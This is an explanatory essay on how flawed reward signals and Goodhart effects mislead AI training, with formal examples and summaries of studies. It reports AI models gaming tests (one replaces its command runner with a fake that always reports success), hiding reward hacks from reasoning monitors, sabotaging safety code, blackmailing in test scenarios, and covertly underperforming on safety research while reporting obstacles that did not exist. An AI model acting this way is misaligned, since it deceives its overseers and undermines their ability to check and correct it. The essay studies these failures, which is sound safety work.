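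The average error weights each outcome by how often it occurs in the data, while the agent picks whichever outcome scores highest. Suppose the call centre's manager trains a reward model on recordings of 10,000 calls, and the operator hangs up at once in exactly one of them. The model correctly gives chatty calls 8 and brisk calls 10, but it gives the hang-up 12 when the right score is 0. Its average error is 12/10,000, or only 0.0012 points on a ten-point scale. Yet an agent that maximizes the score will hang up on everybody, with a regret of 10, the difference between the correct scores for a brisk call and a hang-up.

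A simplified version of the mathematics also shows when the guarantee holds. Write ε for the average error and δ for the share of the data taken up by the rarest outcome. Then

regret ≤ ε / δ

The best outcome by the intended goal is x\*, and the best by the proxy is x̂. The agent chooses x̂ only if Û(x̂) is at least as high as Û(x\*). So if x̂ is worse than x\* by some amount under the intended goal, the errors at the two outcomes must add up to at least that amount. Each error has a weight of at least δ in the average, so their sum, and therefore the loss from choosing x̂, can't exceed ε/δ.

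For the call centre, ε/δ is 0.0012/0.0001, or 12. This guarantees nothing, since regret cannot exceed 10. To be sure of a regret below 1, the manager would need an average error below 0.0001, a hundred-thousandth of the scale.

So the guarantee requires data that cover everything the agent could do, and an error that is small even compared with how often the rarest case appears in the data. A small board game might meet these conditions, but language can't. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible 100-word replies, so almost all of them are missing from the data.

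In practice, developers usually limit how far a model pursues the learned reward by adding a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Fluri and colleagues show that the problem can persist despite this penalty. With the usual form of penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each outcome x by e^(Û(x)/λ) and then rescales, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the operator initially hangs up on one caller in 10,000 and makes brisk calls the rest of the time, and a hang-up scores 2 points more than a brisk call. If λ is 1, hang-ups stay below one in a thousand. If λ is 0.2, the odds of a hang-up rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and the operator hangs up on 69 percent of callers. The penalty works only if it is strong enough for the size of the error, which the developers don't know.

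These are worst-case results. They show that a low average error isn't proof of safety, which is a weaker claim than that real reward models have disastrous errors in the places they have never seen. A reward model that has learned something general about good replies will often be roughly right about new ones. Developers can also collect fresh ratings on whatever the model currently writes, which moves the data towards the places the agent actually goes. (The chance that an agent will find a bad error also depends on how hard it searches.)

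### A learned goal that differs from the reward

Even a flawless reward doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. The classic experiments on this used small agents in simple simulated worlds. In Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), one agent had to visit several coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

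The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem and start exploring. But it followed the bot around the course, avoiding obstacles skilfully while collecting repeated negative rewards. The reward was correct, but throughout training, following the bot had led to the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order, and the agent had learned to follow the bot.

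Shah and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary failure. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. Its score was close to an idle agent's, which is about zero. The agent that followed the anti-expert did much worse than an idle one because its skills still worked. Their definition requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, and that its behaviour there fit a goal other than the intended one. The agent doesn't need to have a desire or any inner representation of a goal.

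In a second, more encouraging experiment from the same work, an agent in a grid world collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always around, so shields were valuable. In longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples, even though it had never received a reward for a shield. When the researchers lengthened the training episodes to 100 steps, so that agents experienced periods without monsters, the error disappeared.

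Varied training seems to be a good remedy when developers know what to vary. This is easy to know in a grid with two kinds of object, but with a general-purpose assistant it is much harder to tell which two goals the training has failed to separate. Making the model more capable doesn't necessarily correct the error. Ngo and colleagues point out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what is good, understanding the world better makes it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

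Language models have shown the same pattern on a small scale. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the assistant asked for the missing values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?"

### Small flaws that spread

An assistant that asks a silly question has a *local* flaw, one that appears only in situations much like those that produced it. A flaw that spreads to unrelated behaviour would be more worrying, because developers could not estimate the damage from the faulty training data.

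In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 requests for help with code. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.) In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming. These answers included harmful advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model essentially never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The paper calls this effect *emergent misalignment*.

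Their most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. After this training, the broad misalignment almost disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. A plausible explanation is that an assistant that secretly sabotages a user's program is probably malicious, and training on such examples made the model more like a malicious character overall. Writing the same code to help a teacher prepare a lesson doesn't imply malice. As in Sam's case, the same behaviour fits more than one aim, and the context determined which one the model learned.

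Later work found the same effect from bad advice in fields other than code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. They tried different learning schedules to look for a model that fitted the narrow training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers, which suggests that the spread of misalignment depends on associations the model already had.

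Nobody deliberately trains a commercial assistant on sabotaged code, but reward hacking arises by accident. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model some ways to cheat on programming tasks, through synthetic documents or its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests of other kinds of behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, and when the researchers asked it for code to help detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style requests then made it behave well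 in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with little training in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. It could stop the program before the tests ran, or recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers. The prompt hinted at both tricks. After a single pass through the problems, in the runs where the model had learned to cheat, it did so nearly 100 percent of the time.

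Those runs also did worse on the misalignment tests. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could fabricate a legal violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. Results did not worsen in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in runs where the prompt described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

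Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model spoke well of reward hacking and kept to this view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its combined score on the misalignment tests ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to break.

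Other attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have been less alarming. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, used openly available models. The models learned to cheat consistently, but broader misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. In the discussion below the post, one of the three agreed that the rates were low on most of the tests and the error bars were fairly wide.

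In two other setups, models learned to cheat but showed almost no broader misalignment. The open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b went through reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks with loopholes, without first seeing documents about cheating. Both came to cheat often, including on some kinds of task they had never seen. GPT-OSS even replaced the program that runs commands on its computer with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero on all but one of the broader misalignment tests, and Kimi had sometimes failed that one before the training. Both do become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples, so they aren't immune.

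It isn't clear why the results differ. The documents may have taught the earlier models to think of reward hacking as a single thing that bad AIs do, whereas a model that discovers dozens of separate tricks may learn only those tricks. The choice of model also seems to matter. In *Investigating reward hacking*, by the open-model research group EleutherAI, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, GPT-OSS models carried a habit of cheating from one problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. There may also be some publication bias, since researchers have mentioned failed, unpublished attempts to produce the effect.

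Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given flaw will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which is a first step toward such predictions.

### The misapplied penalty at Google

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, often with the help of another model, to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google case from October 2026, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

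*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

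If the 26 percent is a fair measure of how much hacking increased overall, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Of these, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, but its main effect was that the model mentioned a smaller share of them.

Ngo and colleagues had warned in 2024 that penalizing the misbehaviour people catch would reward misbehaviour they miss. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The flaw also seems to have stayed local, in that the published figures cover only hacking and how openly the model discussed it. But it damaged the evidence developers would use to find other flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

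Anthropic has had accidents like Google's. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). It warns that they may give a misleading picture of how well current models behave, and that later models could inherit the resulting habits if developers train them on the affected reasoning. It also says that these incidents aren't representative of Anthropic's safety work in general.

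### How well ordinary training works

All of today's leading assistants were trained imperfectly. Their raters made mistakes, their tests had gaps and their data covered a small fraction of what users ask. These assistants still mostly behave acceptably, which suggests that small flaws don't usually ruin a model's behaviour.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives December 2026 results from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent. Several models from other companies cheated in 10 percent or more. The spread between companies suggests that careful developers can remove most cheating, even when they train on imperfect rewards.

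Gray Swan nonetheless thinks developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent with 100 independent opportunities has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1 percent, the chance is over 98 percent.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is a similar case. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes AI companies' safety claims, judges it relatively well aligned by everyday measures and reports that its rate of made-up facts has fallen by more than two thirds. But it also recognizes much more often that it is being tested, and Mowshowitz finds it unclear how much this affects the results.

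Good average behaviour can also hide a narrow flaw. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* discusses an OpenAI model released before GPT-6.2 Astra. When OpenAI's researchers used the model for safety research, they noticed that it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then built matched pairs of coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was to improve AI capabilities, and about 10 percent when it was safety research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

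One suggestion is that the model found the tasks ethically dubious and did them badly instead of refusing openly. Safety research often involves work that looks suspicious out of context, so training may have extended a reasonable lesson about caution too far. There is no evidence that the model was pursuing a plan. The researchers found the behaviour because their own work kept going wrong. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag it as misalignment, and in most of these sessions the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

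## Why optimization pressure magnifies an error

Today's assistants have flawed goals but mostly behave acceptably. The argument's third premise is that the same flaws would do much more damage if a system searched harder. An option can score high on the proxy because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. A search for the highest score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the more options it covers, the more likely it is to find one that the proxy badly overrates.

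*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example, with three possible replies to a prompt:

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives its highest score to C, the worst reply. It still looks sound because it ranks A above B, and the model rarely writes anything but A or B.

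Now suppose the model writes n replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This is *best-of-n sampling*, one of the simplest ways to optimize. With no selection, the average quality is 0.74. With four replies to choose from, it rises to 0.84, because most sets of four contain an A and few contain a C. With 19, it is slightly lower than with no selection. With 100, it is 0.47 and the user gets C 87 percent of the time, although the proxy has not changed.

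### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four types by cause. One type, *regressional Goodhart*, occurs because an imperfect measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking high scores selects for the noise as well as the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in the country is probably not the best player.

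*Extremal Goodhart* happens when a system leaves the conditions in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low when the wind exceeds their design limit. A rule that predicts storm damage from the gauge's readings could be accurate in ordinary weather and fail in a hurricane.

The remaining types involve interfering with the measure. In causal Goodhart, an action breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher alters students' marks or an agent puts a bucket over its head so that it sees fewer dry tomatoes. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure.

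Regressional errors are the easiest to handle, because anyone who knows roughly how noisy a measure is can discount high scores accordingly. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate, because they appear only when the search goes further than it has before.

Carlsmith calls extremal Goodhart the closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that he has seen. Two slightly different goals may rank a small set of options similarly, but extreme optimization searches a much larger set, where that similarity could disappear completely. The option that scores best on the wrong goal would then score no better on the right goal than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because someone would still have to explain when and why the similarity disappears. A simple model gives part of that explanation.

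### Value plus error

Write the proxy as the true value plus an error:

Û = U + X

Suppose that U and X are independent, so that how much the proxy overrates an option doesn't depend on how good the option is. Suppose also that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. What is the expected true value of an option that scores u on the proxy?

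The answer is u/2. Value and error have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, so given the total, their expected sizes must be equal. They add up to u, so each is u/2. More generally, for normal distributions with mean 0,

E[U | Û = u] = u × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X))

If the error has three times the variance of the value, an option's expected true value is a quarter of its score.

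In this model the proxy always overestimates the value of the option it selects, but a harder search always improves the outcome. The best of 10 options by the proxy has an average true value of about 1.1, the best of 1,000 about 2.3, and the best of a million about 3.4. A search that used the true value directly would have reached about 1.5, 3.2 and 4.9. The regret therefore grows from about 0.5 to 1.4 even though the outcome keeps improving, so a larger regret doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse off.

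### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The normal distribution has a light tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that fewer than 1 percent of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average are also at least 5 above it. If the chance of exceeding x is instead proportional to 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 are also above 5.

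In the table below, U is still standard normal, and the error is either normal or heavy-tailed. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has a tail that shrinks like 1/x³.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
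| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, options that score above about 3 get worse as their scores rise. (This error also has a larger variance, but that isn't the reason. A normal error with the same variance would still give a quarter of the score.)

If an option scores 100, for example, nearly all of that score must be error, because a true value anywhere near 100 is almost impossible under a normal distribution. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of 99, and an option with a true value of 0 needs an error of 100. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the likelihoods of those two errors differ by only a few percent. The score is therefore almost no evidence about the true value, and the expected true value falls back towards the average of 0.

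The effect of optimization depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. If the tails are equally heavy, the symmetry argument still gives an average of u/2, but a top-scoring option owes its score almost entirely to value or almost entirely to error, with even odds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the error has a power-law tail heavier than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

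*When is Goodhart catastrophic* calls the fall back to average "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad, and worried that an AI company might read the theorem as proof that its worst case was harmless. The reply was that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing a skill. How bad the fall is also depends on what "average" refers to. For a chatbot, it might be the model's ordinary replies, which are harmless. For a very capable system that chooses among ways to arrange the world, it might be a random arrangement of matter, in which nobody could live.

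### Training with a penalty for change

The usual penalty for moving a model away from its earlier behaviour is proportional to the KL divergence between the old behaviour and the new. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether this penalty protects against a flawed reward. It proves that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

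The construction is simple. Choose a very high score t. Let the model behave as before, except that with probability 10/t it writes a reply that scores above t. This raises the average reward by at least about 10 for any large t. The KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) × ln((10/t) / P(t))

where P(t) is how often the original model scores above t. Suppose P(t) is 1/t³. The divergence is then about 0.15 when t is 1,000, and only about 0.0003 when t is a million. In that last case, the model behaves normally 99,999 times out of 100,000 and writes an absurdly overrated reply once. If the tail is light, for instance if P(t) is e^(−t), this doesn't work, because the logarithm grows as fast as t and the divergence stays near 10.

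Kwa and colleagues consider policies that hardly differ from the original model even as their reward grows without limit. They prove that if true value is light-tailed, its average under these policies stays close to the original model's.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, so the true value could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, because a model that already has a very high reward could then gain more by letting quality fall than by cheating less often. They also prove that if value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and there is no limit to how good a reply can be, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

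Because the tails matter, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one to also score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also used a search algorithm to construct text with a high reward. The highest-scoring text it found was so unlike ordinary writing that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13, but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

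This is reassuring about those two models, although nobody can search all possible texts. Future rewards may be heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that earns its reward by trading shares would have a heavy-tailed reward because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the tail, but the agent would then have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Designs called quantilizers instead limit how much more likely any outcome can become.

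### Errors that depend on the value

Light-tailed errors are enough for safety only if they are independent of the true value, which they probably aren't. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of smiling faces, which are good evidence of happy people until someone fills the world with artificial ones. The error is then nothing like random noise.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which making a proxy more accurate makes optimization less useful. Let the true value be standard normal and let the error be normal with standard deviation 2. If every option has this error, an option that scores 20 has an expected true value of 4. Now remove the error from every option whose true value is above 1 or below −1. The proxy is now exactly right about all the best options. But an option that scores 20 is almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because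 an option with a true value of 20 is far rarer. However high the score, the expected true value stays at 1 or below. (The paper says it tends to 0. The correct limit is 1, since the better options within the mediocre range need less luck, but this doesn't affect the point.)

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds the same effect in problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose a reward model gives right answers higher scores on average, but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n sampling at first picks more right answers and later fewer. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

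n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose the averages differ by 1. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, the turning point is at about 270,000 samples, and if they differ by 0.3, it is at about 260. A small change in the spread of the errors can therefore decide whether anyone ever reaches the decline.

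### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of this effect. It used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now long out of date. Comparing a reward model's scores with people's real opinions would have taken an enormous number of human ratings, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the true value. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

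The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The curves fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

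Best-of-n sampling can take many samples to reach even a low d, because its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold score then peaks at a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, but the gain doesn't disappear until a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its original behaviour, so the falling part of the curve matters more there in practice.

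As reward models got larger, β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

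In the formula for independent normal errors, the true value always rises with the proxy, so some other kind of error must cause the fall in true value. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, with answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

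"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a gold model in place of human raters, so its curves don't capture mistakes in human ratings. The paper also predicts that its formulas would break down if a model became able to manipulate its proxy deliberately, which GPT-3 could not do. Current models can sometimes do this, as when GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, so overoptimization evidently occurs even without a separate reward model.

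### Sudden changes with capability

Developers can plan for a gradual decline in true reward more easily than for a sudden drop. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden drops in experiments with small agents. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulations (traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game) and trained agents of widely varying size on them. The larger agents usually got more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they got less true reward. In four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly once the agent passed a certain size.

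In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The intended goal was short commutes, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

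This was the only proxy that was negatively correlated with the true reward. Most of the others remained strongly correlated with it even after training had made things worse, so a measure that tracks the goal on ordinary behaviour may still be unsafe to optimize. However, four of the nine proxies caused no drop in the true reward. When the researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger agents flew better and so also scored more points.

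*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a similar jump while training two language models on programming problems in a setup they could exploit. For about 10 steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then turned to solving the problems honestly, until at around step 25 they found a cheat that worked and switched to it. Both models went through these phases in all five repetitions. Someone who stopped watching at step 20 would have concluded that training had ended the cheating.

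### Decline or plateau

The largest recent remeasurement is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the number of samples that gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that point grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent.

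Aouad and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the gain, for normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization raises the ceiling while K is small. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the data contain no more information to exploit. With 300 relevant comparisons (pM = 300), this happens when K is about 5.7, which corresponds to picking the best of about 800 replies.

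After that point, the true reward may level off or fall, depending on the proxy. In their proof, the proxy is each reply's expected true reward given the data, so it already discounts for uncertainty, as *Embedded Agency* recommends for regressional errors. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, so that reward levels off instead of falling. Real reward models have no such guarantee, because they may give wrong scores with high confidence to replies unlike any in their data.

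Other recent work also finds that optimizing an imperfect proxy need not reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, or reverse once in either direction. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives conditions under which, once an extra sample stops helping, no further sample will help. Under those conditions, developers could stop at the peak, although an average over easy and hard prompts can have several peaks.

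Performance declined in several training runs from 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions, whose reward included separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well founded and for the right format. The reward stood at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on exploitable rewards made models worse than they were before, contrary to the common expectation that a flawed reward is at worst useless.

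*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning, and it concludes that most ordinary models can still benefit from training on such a reward. But further fine-tuning could give the other models a tendency to cheat. Some then stopped improving and turned to cheating, while others abandoned correct solutions they had already learned. The same flaw did little harm to a model that never found it but made other models worse. This fits the proof by Marklund and colleagues that an agent of limited capability can do useful work despite a poor proxy.

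The measured curves therefore decline in some settings and plateau in others. Researchers could tell which was happening only because they had a second measure, such as a gold model or a set of held-out questions. A developer who watches only the proxy score may see it rise in both cases.

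## When the goal omits something people value

A proxy can correctly measure everything it covers and still fail because it leaves something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) quotes an early statement by Stuart Russell that a system optimizing a function of only some of the variables in the world will often set the others to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this claim in a model.

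### Attributes that compete for resources

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each *attribute* that people value. More of any attribute is always better. Raising an attribute uses resources, and a constraint rules out any state that needs more resources than exist. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. People give the AI a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the AI gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

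Theorem 1 states that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its floor. If an omitted attribute is still above its floor, the AI can lower it slightly, which frees resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on an attribute the proxy covers would raise the proxy, so the AI hasn't finished optimizing. The argument works for any method of optimization, regardless of how much people value the omitted attribute.

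It matters whether the proxy always rewards more of what it covers. An AI that wants to make as many widgets as possible would benefit from taking over the world's industry, but one that only has to make the usual number could apparently just do its job. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post, questions for this reason whether Russell's claim is obvious. It also points out that output fluctuates in an uncertain world. An AI that loses points for missing its target would want unusually small fluctuations, so it might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere. A modest target is therefore less safe than it looks, although the AI would gain very little from removing the last small fluctuations.

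### A recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when every attribute is 5.

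Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy. Suppose the floors are at zero and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 4 and the other two attributes at 5, for a total of 18. It might then go through these states:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
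| 4 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 5.8 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.0 | 1 | 14.0 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true value rises while there is unused attention, then falls as the system takes attention away from diversity and well-being. When the proxy reaches 12.8, about 91 percent of its maximum, people are still better off than they were at the start. The last step adds only about 1 percent to the proxy but reduces the true value by 1.9.

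Now suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 3, for a total of 8. The final state is the same, so the true value rises from 8 to 14.1. Diversity and well-being still fall to zero, but people gain overall because so much attention was wasted at the start. The regret is 5.9 in both cases, because the best state is still worth 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a system that starts from a chronological or random ranking. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared chronological feeds with real ones that rank posts by predicted engagement. They collected the first ten tweets that each kind of feed would have shown to 806 Twitter users, and asked the users about every tweet. The tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the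 chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). These tweets also made readers feel worse about those opponents, and users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility but possibly more content that agreed with the user's existing views, so even a better proxy may omit something else that people value.

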